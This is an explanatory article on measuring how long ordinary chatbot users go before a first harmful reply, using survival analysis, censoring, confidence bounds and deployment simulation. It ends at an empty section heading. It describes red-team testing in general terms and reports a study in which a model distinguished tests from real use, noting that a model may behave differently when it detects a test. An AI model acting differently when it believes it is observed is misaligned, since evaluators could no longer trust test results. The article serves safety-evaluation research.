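# Time to first harmful output by ordinary users as a safety metric

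## What safety tests measure before release, and what they leave out

Time to first harmful output is a proposed measure of how safe an artificial intelligence (AI) system is for its users. It is how much a person uses the system, counted in messages, minutes or some other unit, before first receiving a harmful output, meaning a response or action that breaks a stated safety standard. The measure concerns ordinary users, who have no special expertise, use the system for their own purposes and are not trying to make it fail. It applies mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer text with text and increasingly run code or operate websites for the user.

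Developers test these models heavily before release, but most of the testing checks whether anyone can cause an adversarial failure, which is a harmful output that someone worked to obtain. It does not measure how soon an ordinary user will encounter an incidental failure, which is a harmful output the user was not seeking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A skilled attacker might get a harmful output from one model within an hour, while ordinary users go months without a bad reply. Another model might withstand every attack its testers know but occasionally give dangerous medical advice to a person who asked in good faith.

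### How developers test a model

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the usual components, and much of it reports results on fixed sets of prompts. The main set resembles difficult conversations that real users have with released systems, and OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A person or another model judges whether each of the new model's replies breaks the company's safety policies, and the score is the share of replies that don't. OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the finished product.

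The test prompts are deliberately difficult. OpenAI explained in an earlier system card, for its ChatGPT agent, that recent models answered its older standard set almost perfectly, so the set no longer showed small changes in safety. Comparing two good models requires prompts on which at least one of them fails, so the score depends partly on how hard the test's builders looked for such prompts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on harmful single-turn requests (one user message and the model's reply), longer conversations, and harmless requests, which show whether a model refuses too much.

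In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice at Microsoft, where the team starts from a harm that would matter in the real world and works backward to how someone could cause it. The team also explores kinds of harm for which no fixed test set exists yet. Programs now do part of this work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions, another answered them, and a trained classifier picked out the offensive answers.

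Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful output. An attempt may be one prompt, one conversation or a whole series of tries, and the rate depends heavily on which one testers count. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, automated attackers adjust their approach during the conversation, and the model passes a test of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would withstand 10 attempts about 90% of the time and 100 attempts about 37% of the time.

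Small trials come closer to everyday use. OpenAI first deployed Astra on a restricted basis, then made it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. But an AI company's employees are not typical of the public, and a short trial will probably miss rare failures. If a harmful reply occurs on average once in 100,000 turns, a trial of 10,000 turns has about a 90% chance of containing none.

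### Why the scores are not frequencies

OpenAI attaches a warning to its hard prompts: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI had used the same words in its system card for GPT-5.2. The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that users' requests fall into kinds, that kind *i* makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of all turns, and that the model fails on it with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. The rate of harmful replies in ordinary use is then

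*r* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *p<sub>i</sub>*.

A hard test set estimates *p* for a few kinds of request and leaves *w* unknown. A model that fails on 10% of such a set produces 1,000 harmful replies per million turns if prompts like these make up one turn in 100, but only one per million if they make up one turn in 100,000. The test score is the same in both cases, and neither rate includes failures on requests that the set's builders never thought of.

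In an experiment by Perez and colleagues, the rate of offensive replies varied widely with the questions asked, even though the chatbot and the grader stayed the same. A model that listed things to ask someone produced half a million questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke such replies, the rate rose above 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the same word, so the higher rate largely counted one weakness repeatedly. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot's users would get offensive replies, because they wrote none of the questions.

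Red teams also look for incidental failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that their team imitates both attackers and harmless users who stumble on a fault. This can show that an incidental failure exists, but not how often it happens, because testers do not make each kind of request as often as users do.

Another difficulty is that conventional safety tests are easy to distinguish from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, apparently because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model that can detect those cues may behave differently when they are present. The experiment does not show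 that models do this, but it means evaluators cannot simply assume that behavior in tests will carry over to the product.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether hard prompts predict the direction of change from one model to the next. Among types of disallowed content whose rate in real use had risen or fallen by a factor of 1.5 or more, the prompts predicted the direction correctly in 54% of cases, barely better than chance, though the comparison covers few categories and only one developer's models. The researchers still consider such tests crucial for dangerous situations too rare to appear in a sample of traffic. To estimate how often disallowed content will occur, they propose deployment simulation, which means giving an unreleased model the openings of real past conversations and grading its next reply.

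### Mean time to failure and the operational profile

Long before chatbots existed, engineers were asking how long a product would work before it failed. Lyu's *Introduction* to a handbook of software reliability defines reliability as the probability that software will run without failure for a given period in a given environment. Under this definition, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. The flaw in the code that causes a failure is called a fault, and a program may contain many faults that very few users ever encounter.

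Mean time to failure is the expected time until a failure occurs. For parts that nobody repairs, such as LED lamps, IEEE's *Mean Time To Fail (MTTF)* describes it as the average operating time to the first and only failure across many identical units. The calculation is simplest when the hazard, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far, is a constant λ. *Exponential*, a page in NIST's engineering handbook, gives the mean in that case as 1/λ. This mean overstates the typical lifetime, because half of all units fail by 0.693/λ and about 63% fail by 1/λ. If a chatbot had a constant hazard of one harmful reply per 100,000 turns, the mean time to the first one would be 100,000 turns, but one user in a hundred would see one within about 1,000 turns.

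For software, the time to failure depends on what people do with the program. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, begin from the observation that any serious program has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Their answer is the operational profile, a list of the inputs a program receives in service together with how often each one occurs. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, recalls that the purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that the resulting reliability figures would reflect real use. The procedure has few steps:

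- Define what counts as a failure and set a target failure rate.
- Choose test cases in proportion to the profile.
- Record the running time between failures.
- Keep testing, and repairing faults, until the data show with a chosen level of confidence that the program has met the target.

In one worked example, a program failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time while engineers corrected faults. The fitted model estimated the current failure rate at roughly 0.85 per hour, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.47. A manager could compare that estimate with a release target.

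Musa and Ackerman note that system testing is used both to decide whether a product is good enough to pass on and to find faults so they can be removed. Reliability measurement mainly serves the decision. Red teaming and hard prompts are more like fault-finding, where it makes sense to test where failures are most likely. Software testers also made failures more frequent, by cutting repetitive test cases. In one example, failures occurred twice as fast in the laboratory as in the field, so the testers expected half the measured failure rate in operation. A hard-prompt score has no such conversion factor. Williams and colleagues tried to supply one by fitting earlier models' scores to their failure rates in real use and applying the fit to GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates were less accurate than those from deployment simulation in six of nine categories of disallowed content, and more accurate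 in the other three.

*Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports data from a study of nine major IBM products that show how much difference the profile makes. Failures that users would see less than once in 1,580 years of use accounted for 61.6% of all fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would meet. Fixes for the most frequent failures made up 1.4% of the total and removed 53.7% of the failures a typical user would meet. Cobb and Mills calculated that, per fix, testing in proportion to use was 21 times as effective at lengthening the mean time to failure as tests designed to exercise every path through the program.

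Their calculation gives every failure the same weight. A fault that kills someone once in 5,000 years of use counts for less than one that spoils a printout every year. The number of copies in use also matters, because a million copies in constant use accumulate 1,580 years of use in about 14 hours. The accuracy of the figures also depends on the operational profile used to calculate them. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that a large industrial system's reliability in a beta test, a trial before general release, differed from what its engineers had expected. They attributed the gap to differences in the operational profile.

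### Toxic text from innocuous openings

Language-model researchers arrived at a similar count in 2020, when the leading models continued whatever text they received. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, generate 25 continuations of each first half. They counted a continuation as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, an automated service that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude or disrespectful.

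Offensive openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, and non-toxic openings did so in 44% to 60%. GPT-2's figure for non-toxic openings was 48%, which implies that on average at least 2.6% of its continuations were toxic. The share would be exactly 2.6% if every opening carried the same risk, and higher if the risk varied. The researchers also had the models write without an opening and tracked the worst toxicity score as the number of passages grew. All five models produced a passage scoring above 0.5 within 100 passages, and most produced one above 0.9 within 1,000. This measure is close to a time to first harmful output, counted in generated passages.

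These results are out of date because the models had none of the safety training that current chatbots receive. Rudeness is also a narrow standard of harm. Gehman and colleagues chose their sentences to cover the range of toxicity evenly, so the openings do not represent how people used the models. The grading tool agreed with the researchers' own judgments on only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, and they warn that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities. Still, the dataset drew attention to repeated harmless use, and other developers adopted it. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a language model of the same name, remarked that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

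### A measure without a standard form

Time to first harmful output has no settled name or standard method of measurement. Related measures use different units. Watchdog groups report how many minutes their researchers, posing as users, spent with a chatbot before it produced something harmful. Developers who study their own traffic tend to report how many of every 100,000 replies a grader judges harmful. Such estimates have begun to appear in release documents. The system card for GPT-5.6 has a section in which OpenAI uses deployment simulation to forecast changes in disallowed content, next to the section on hard prompts.

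Deciding whether a model's release should depend on time to first harmful output is harder than deciding whether to publish the measure. Musa's engineers could stop testing when the failure rate reached its target because they had already agreed on what counted as a failure, who the users were and how they used the program. A release rule for an AI model would need the same agreement. It would also need a way to handle harms so grave that even a very long average time to the first one would be too short.

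## Defining the measure: the clock, the event and the population

Suppose that a user sends a series of messages, and that a grader (a person or model that judges outputs) checks each reply against a stated safety standard. Let *Y<sub>j</sub>* equal 1 if reply number *j* is harmful by that standard and 0 if it is not. The time to first harmful output is the number of the first harmful reply:

*T* = min{*j* ≥ 1 : *Y<sub>j</sub>* = 1}.

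If the first six replies are acceptable and the seventh is harmful, *T* is 7. If no reply is harmful, *T* is infinite. Replies after the first harmful one don't affect *T*, so a user who gets a single harmful reply at turn 7 has the same *T* as one who gets a harmful reply at every turn from the seventh on.

Researchers have applied this formula to other series of outputs. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many times a model must answer one prompt before it gives an unsafe answer. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) counts the rounds of a conversation before a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, so its event is an error and not necessarily a harm. Medical statisticians have long used survival analysis to study times like these. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn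 and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, advises them to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. Either choice can change the result for a chatbot by a large factor.

### Choosing the clock

Time in minutes is easy for the public to understand, but the clock runs even while the user types, reads or does nothing. The result also depends on the order of the questions, since a harmful reply at minute 40 may mean only that the user asked for it at minute 39. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) illustrates these weaknesses. The campaign group's researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and spent up to two hours on each, guided by a list of 20 prompts. They recorded the first harmful reply after 2 minutes on two of the accounts and after 20 minutes on the third. Because they were asking for dangerous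 advice, these times don't measure how soon a user would get a harmful reply without seeking one.

The measured time also depends on when the clock starts. According to its stated method, the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted from the moment the researchers finished registering and rounded up to the next whole minute. But its account of one case puts the first harmful reply within two minutes of "the first interaction", and *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a post on its website, uses the phrase "within 2 minutes of interacting with the platform". The difference hardly matters for an event at 72 minutes, the latest the group recorded, but it could matter a good deal for one at two minutes, where the rounding alone means the true time was anywhere between one minute and two. Ordinary users may not ask their first question until days after they register.

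Counting turns, as developers do when they report failures per 100,000 replies, keeps typing speed and idle time from affecting the measure. But turns vary in size. A turn in a casual chat may be one sentence, while a coding agent may call other programs hundreds of times during a task, and each call could do damage.

Davidov and colleagues measure time in repeated generations, or fresh answers to the same prompt. Their example is a request for a joke that would make the user's grandfather laugh. The model may produce many harmless jokes before one that demeans a minority. This clock measures how risky a particular prompt is, which helps a developer decide where to put extra safeguards. It does not measure how long one person can use the product before seeing a harmful output, because few people send the same prompt hundreds of times.

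A clock can also count conversations, but the result then depends on how long they are. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, at random, a user will see the first harmful reply, on average, in about the 200th conversation if each lasts five turns, and in about the 20th if each lasts 50, although both amount to about 1,000 turns.

Days of use raise a similar problem, because people's habits change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If the risk per turn stayed constant, the risk per day would rise by half, and an analyst working in days might conclude that the model was getting worse. Days are still the natural unit for telling people what to expect, but figures in days need to include an assumption about turns per day.

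### Survival, hazard and censoring

The survival curve, *S*(*t*) = Pr(*T* > *t*), is the share of users who have had no harmful output after *t* turns. If 1,000 people start using a chatbot and 980 have had no harmful output after 50 turns, *S*(50) is 0.98. The hazard, *h*(*t*) = Pr(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*), is the share of users with no harmful output before turn *t* who get their first one at that turn. If all 980 continue and two get their first harmful output at turn 51, the hazard at that turn is 2/980, or about 0.2%.

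Anyone who knows the hazard at every turn can work out the survival curve, and the reverse. To get through *t* turns a user has to get through each one in order, so Li and colleagues write

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

For example, if the hazards at the first three turns are 1%, 2% and 5%, *S*(3) is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, so about 92% of users complete the third turn without a harmful reply.

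Most studies end before every user has had a harmful output. If someone stops after 40 acceptable replies, the researchers know only that *T* is greater than 40. Statisticians call this right censoring. Li and colleagues challenged each correct answer at most eight times, so when a model never changed its answer, they knew only that *T* was greater than 8. Davidov and colleagues point out that a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe answer will almost certainly produce none in 10 attempts, and that a program trained on such results could wrongly learn that the prompt carries no risk.

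Times can also be left-censored or interval-censored. Suppose a survey asks people, a month after they signed up, whether they have ever had a harmful reply. If a person answers yes, the first one came at an unknown point during that month, so the time is left-censored. If graders instead check a user's history on two dates and find a harmful reply only on the second, the first one came between the checks, so the time is interval-censored.

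The usual way to draw a survival curve from right-censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Clark and colleagues explain step by step. At each event, the analyst multiplies the survival so far by the fraction of people still under observation who got through it. Imagine ten users whom researchers follow for up to 100 turns:

- One gets a harmful reply at turn 20. Nine of the ten got through, so survival falls to 0.90.
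- Two stop using the chatbot at turn 40 without having had one. Survival stays at 0.90, but only seven people remain under observation.
- One of the seven gets a harmful reply at turn 60. Survival falls to 0.90 × 6/7, or about 0.77.
- The other six reach turn 100 without one, so the estimate of *S*(100) is 77%.

Counting the two users who left as safe would give 80%, and excluding them would give 75%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses the fact that they completed 40 turns without a harmful output.

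The method is valid only if the people who leave are as likely to have a later event as those who stay. In cancer trials, patients sometimes withdraw because they are getting worse. Chatbot users might leave because the replies have become disturbing, or stop writing during a personal crisis. The people who remained would then be at lower risk than those who left, and the curve would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

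### A constant chance per turn

The simplest model gives every reply the same chance *p* of being harmful, whatever came before. *T* then has a geometric distribution, like the number of throws needed to roll a six with a die. This is the turn-by-turn version of the constant-hazard model of product lifetimes. The mean is 1/*p*, and the median is about 0.69/*p* when *p* is small. The survival curve is *S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

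For example, Williams and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that GPT-5.4 produced 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns in ChatGPT traffic from two weeks in March. They defined a failure as "unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide" and used a model to grade the traffic. With *p* = 0.000037, the mean time to the first failure is about 27,000 turns and the median is about 18,700. For someone who takes 10 turns a day, the median is a little over five years.

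A million people taking 10 turns a day take 10 million turns between them. At the same rate, they get 370 self-harm failures a day, or about one every four minutes. The five years and the four minutes come from the same value of *p*, but the clock measures one person's use in the first case and everyone's in the second. Doubling the number of users halves the time between failures for the user base as a whole but doesn't change it for an individual.

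Ten turns a day is an assumption. OpenAI (2025) reported in July that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day and that its tools had over half a billion active users, or roughly five messages per user per day. At five turns a day, the median would be about 10 years. If a user began at 10 turns a day, rose steadily to 15 over the first six months and stayed there, the median would be about three and a half years.

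The rate is also not purely one for ordinary users, because the traffic may include people who were trying to make the model fail. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Five years is also much longer than any one model stays current. The study sampled four successive models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, within eight months. The median therefore expresses the rate on a human scale and does not predict what any user will experience over the next five years.

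The choice of event matters even more than the number of turns a day. Williams and colleagues tracked 11 categories of disallowed content in GPT-5.4's replies. Self-harm was the rarest and sexual content the most common, at 110.2 per 100,000 turns. One reply may fall into several categories, so the rate of replies in any of the 11 is between 110.2 and 311.5 per 100,000 turns, the upper figure being the sum of all the categories. Under the same constant-chance model, the median time to such a reply is between about 220 and 630 turns. At 10 turns a day, the user who could expect to go five years without a self-harm failure could expect only three to nine weeks without a failure in any category. However, the harms in this wider event are not equally serious.

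### The same rate with the risk on a few users

So far, every user has had the same risk. Suppose instead that 99% of users never have a self-harm failure, perhaps because only the other 1% talk to the chatbot about suicide. If everyone still takes 10 turns a day, each user in that 1% must have 100 times the average rate, or 370 failures per 100,000 turns, to keep the total number of failures the same. Their median time to first failure falls to about 187 turns, or 19 days.

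The table compares the two cases for a million users who each take 10 turns a day and carry on after a failure.

| | Equal risk for everyone | All the risk on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 turns | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Time between failures in the whole user base | about 4 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Failures in a year | about 135,000 | about 135,000 |
| Median time to a user's first failure | about 5 years | 19 days for the 1%, never for the rest |
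| Users with at least one failure after 30 days | about 11,000 | about 6,700 |
| Users with at least one failure after a year | about 126,000 | about 10,000 |

Both cases have the same average rate, the same total number of failures and the same time to first failure across the whole user base. But when everyone has the same risk, about one user in eight has a failure during the year, and few have more than one. When 1% of users carry all the risk, only those users have failures, with an average of 13 or 14 each. The second case is probably worse if the harm comes from repeated bad advice to someone in danger, even though fewer people are affected.

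The published rate is equally consistent with both columns. Williams and colleagues sampled individual turns and reported only totals, and an automatic process had already removed the identifiers that linked conversations to accounts. This protects privacy but prevents anyone using the data from following one person from turn to turn. Measuring *T* for individual users requires a record of each person's use over time, or volunteers who agree to provide one.

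A rate per turn also gives most weight to the people who use the product most. If nine people take one turn a day and another person takes 91, about 91% of the turns in a random sample will come from that one person. A study of the typical user would have to sample people first and then look at their turns.

### When a time adds something to a rate

If every turn carries the same independent risk for every user, *T* gives no information beyond the rate. Davidov and colleagues note that each value of *p* then corresponds to exactly one distribution of times. A median of 18,700 turns, for example, is equivalent to a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns, though the public might find the time easier to understand.

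Davidov and colleagues argue for asking when a model will fail, instead of how likely it is to fail, because one answer may depend on the answers before it. This happens, for example, when a user asks ChatGPT to try again, or when an attacker adapts to each refusal. *T* still has a clear meaning in such cases, but no single probability per answer determines it. A researcher can still calculate an average rate, but can't use it alone to work out how long a user will go without a failure.

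Uneven risk has the same effect, and there is some evidence of how much risk can vary between prompts. After its timed sessions, the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent each of its 60 prompts to the model 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful, or 53%. Of the 60 prompts, 24 drew no harmful replies. If every prompt had carried a 53% risk, the chance of a given prompt drawing 20 acceptable replies in a row would have been less than one in a million. The other 36 prompts drew all 638 harmful replies, so 89% of the replies to them were harmful. On a clock of repeated generations, *T* was therefore probably 1 or 2 for most of the 36 and more than 20 for the other 24, and the 53% average describes hardly any of the prompts. The researchers wrote the prompts to test dangerous subjects, so the split may be less extreme across ordinary requests, but assuming equal risk would still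 cause an error in the same direction.

The hazard may also change with use. Two hypothetical chatbots could both average one harmful reply per 1,000 turns over a user's first 1,000 turns. One has the same risk at every turn, while the other has a 1% chance of a harmful reply at each of the first 100 turns and none after that, perhaps because it learns what a new user does not want. About 63% of users of either chatbot get at least one harmful reply within the 1,000 turns, but the median time to that reply is 693 turns for the steady chatbot and 69 for the other. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to try the product for a week. The hazard can also rise, for instance as a single conversation grows longer.

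Real rates vary over time. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks, so they cannot attribute the variation to users alone. Whatever the cause, a rate from one fortnight is weak evidence about the hazard a year later.

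A survival curve for a mixed group can make a product look safer over time even though no individual's risk has changed. For the million users in the table's right-hand column, the average hazard starts at 3.7 per 100,000 turns. After 300 turns, about two thirds of the high-risk users have had their first failure, so the average hazard among users who haven't had one is only about 1.2 per 100,000, and the product looks three times safer. An analyst would have to separate users by their level of risk to tell this apart from a real improvement.

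### Why a mean misleads, and what to report instead

The mean overstates the typical time to failure even when the hazard is constant, and it does so much more when risk differs between users. Suppose half of users have a failure risk of one in 1,000 per turn and the other half have a risk of one in a million. The mean time to failure is 1,000 turns for the high-risk half and one million for the low-risk half, so the mean for everyone is about 500,000 turns. Yet nearly a third of all users have had a failure by turn 1,000. The low-risk users pull the mean up, and making them even safer would raise it further without helping anyone in the high-risk half.

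Inverting the average rate does not give the mean either. In this example the average rate is almost exactly one failure per 2,000 turns, so its inverse is 2,000 turns, but the true mean is about 250 times as long. In general, the average of 1/*p* is larger than 1 divided by the average of *p* unless everyone has the same *p*. If some users have no risk, as in the right-hand column of the table, the mean is infinite. In that column the median is infinite too, because fewer than half of users ever have a failure. A developer could truthfully report an infinite mean or median while 10,000 people were receiving dangerous replies.

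A mean also depends on the part of the curve with the least data. Clark and colleagues explain that medical researchers rarely use it because survival times are skewed, with many early events and a few very late ones. Estimates near the end of a study are uncertain because few people remain under observation. If most of a chatbot's users have had no failure, an analyst would have to assume the curve's shape over decades of unobserved use to calculate the mean.

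Survival at a fixed horizon avoids these difficulties. Cancer researchers commonly report the share of patients alive after five years, which was 29% in the ovarian cancer study that Clark and colleagues use as an example. The equivalent for a chatbot is *S*(300), the share of users who have received no harmful output in their first, say, 300 turns. This figure exists even if some users have no risk, and researchers who have followed enough people for 300 turns can estimate it without assuming anything about later turns. If every user had the same risk, GPT-5.4's self-harm rate would give an *S*(300) of 98.9%.

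Survival at a fixed horizon is still an average over users. If 1% of users carried all the risk, *S*(300) would be 99.3% for the whole user base, which looks slightly better than if all users had equal risk, but about 33% for the high-risk users. A fixed horizon is therefore a safer summary than a mean only when the developer also reports it for the groups most likely to be at risk, which requires identifying them. It is also best to report more than one horizon, because the two invented chatbots with medians of 69 and 693 turns have almost the same survival at turn 1,000 and only an earlier horizon would distinguish them.

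For rare failures, survival figures such as 98.9% and 99.3% are hard to tell apart on a graph. Some authors cut off the lower part of the vertical axis, which makes a small drop look large. Clark and colleagues advise against this and suggest plotting 1 − *S*(*t*), the share of people who have had the event. For the self-harm example with equal risk, that share is 1.1% after 300 turns, or about 11,000 out of a million users.

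## Estimating a time too long to observe

A developer may test a new model on 10,000 turns and see no harmful reply. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which is more than 10,000 a second. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a million turns would happen about 2,500 times a day, but the test would almost certainly miss it. To state a time to first harmful output for such a model, an evaluator has to estimate a time much longer than the test.

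### What a clean test proves

Suppose that every turn has the same independent chance *p* of a harmful reply. The chance that a test of *n* turns contains none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes a clean test only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

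*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate at about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for any *n* above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%.

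An upper bound on the failure rate also gives a lower bound on the time to the first failure. If every turn has the same chance *p* of failure, the median time to the first failure is 0.69/*p* turns, so a test of *n* turns with no failures supports a median of at least 0.23*n* turns. The last column below assumes 2.5 billion messages a day.

| Turns tested without a failure | Upper bound per 100,000 turns | Lower bound on one user's median time | Failures a day at the upper bound |
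|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 2,300 turns | 750,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 23,000 turns | 75,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 231,000 turns | 7,500 |

A model that only just meets a target is also unlikely to pass a test based on this rule. To show that a model's rate is below 3.7 per 100,000, the self-harm rate estimated for GPT-5.4, a tester needs about 81,000 turns without a failure. A model with exactly that rate would achieve this only one time in 20. To have an even chance, its true rate would have to be less than a quarter of the target. If one failure occurs, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

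These figures assume that turns are independent. Replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 turns from 100 long conversations may give much less information than 10,000 independent trials.

Graders also have to recognize a failure when it appears, which is harder if nobody has seen that kind before. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, they assumed they would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least 10 times. They also allowed for as many as 10 new kinds. Their detection threshold was therefore 2.86 per 100,000, nearly seven times the 0.43 that the rule of three gives for a sample of that size.

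### The same problem in self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles, *n*, such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used the formula behind the rule of three, *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a failure.

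American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

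The rates of less serious events are easier to estimate. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Similarly, about 2,700 chatbot turns without disallowed sexual content would be enough to show that a model produces it less often than GPT-5.4, but ruling out a harm that occurs once in a billion turns would take three billion turns without that harm. Running conversations in parallel costs developers far less than driving cars, so they can test for rarer harms, but some will still be too rare to rule out.

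Kalra and Paddock treat the miles driven as the only evidence of safety. A safety researcher objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025. The researcher thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence, because nobody would build a car without precautions that already justify some. But the answer depends heavily on how much confidence there was before the driving started, and strong claims remain hard to prove. A chatbot developer could likewise point to safety training and filters as prior evidence, but would have to justify how much weight to give them.

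### A lower bound for each prompt

Davidov and colleagues estimate a number of answers that a model will probably give before its first unsafe one. Their clock counts repeated answers to a single prompt, not a person's use of the product. For a new prompt *x*, they want a lower bound *L*(*x*) such that the true time *T* is at least *L*(*x*) for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The procedure is as follows:

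1. Draw prompts at random from the distribution of interest and divide them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Generate many answers to each training prompt and have a grader mark the unsafe ones. Train a program to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many answers it will take before the chance of an unsafe one reaches a given level τ.
3. Give each calibration prompt a limit *C* on the number of answers, so that the total stays within a fixed budget.
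4. Generate answers to each calibration prompt until an unsafe one appears or the limit is reached. In the second case the time is censored.
5. Use these results to correct the predictions, then apply the corrected program to new prompts.

The correction matters because the program may be badly wrong. For each level τ, the researchers estimate how often an unsafe answer arrives before the predicted time *q*<sub>τ</sub>(*x*). A calibration prompt can settle this only if its limit is at least as long as the prediction. The researchers use only those prompts and give each one a weight *w*, equal to 1 divided by its chance of getting a limit that long. If the chance was one in four, the prompt counts as four. With *m* calibration prompts, the estimated share of predictions that fail is

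*α̂*(τ) = (1/*m*) Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* × 1{*T<sub>i</sub>* < *q*<sub>τ</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ *C<sub>i</sub>*},

where the term in braces counts as 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. For 90% coverage, they raise τ as far as they can while this share stays at or below 10%. The prediction at that level becomes the lower bound.

The reliability of the correction depends on how the researchers allocate the budget. A limit shorter than the predicted time is useless for the check, and a longer one wastes answers. The best version of the method therefore randomly gives each calibration prompt either exactly its predicted number of answers or none, with probabilities that minimize the average weight. If one prompt's predicted time is four times as long as another's, it has about half the chance of receiving any answers. The researchers must fix these limits before generating any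 answers, because extending a run after seeing its results would invalidate the calibration.

The guarantee holds for any language model, however poor the original predictions are, but it includes a margin for sampling error. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, 95% certainty and a 90% target, the paper's formula guarantees coverage of about 87% at best. If the longest permitted prediction is 10 times the average budget per prompt, the guaranteed coverage falls to about 72%. Actual coverage can be much closer to the target, as it was in the experiments.

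The first experiment used 100,000 simulated prompts with known risks, 90% of them highly likely to draw unsafe answers. The uncorrected predictions missed the 90% coverage target. A simple scheme that set limits regardless of the prompts covered too few cases on small budgets and too many on large ones. The optimized scheme stayed close to 90% coverage and varied least between runs.

The second experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and about 30 million answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. An automated classifier marked an answer as unsafe if its toxicity score exceeded 0.5. This time the uncorrected predictions were too cautious, while the simple scheme gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The optimized scheme was again close to 90% at every budget tested, and its bounds grew longer as the budget increased.

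The coverage is an average over all prompts, which is a serious weakness when dangerous prompts are rare. If 5% of prompts are dangerous, the bound could be wrong for every one of them and still hold for more than 90% of all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the longest bounds and assuming 90% coverage for that group. They also treat the classifier's labels as correct and assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

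The optimized method also caps its bounds, and in the second experiment the cap was under 2,400 answers. For a prompt with a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe answer, the method could establish only that the first unsafe answer would probably come after the cap.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

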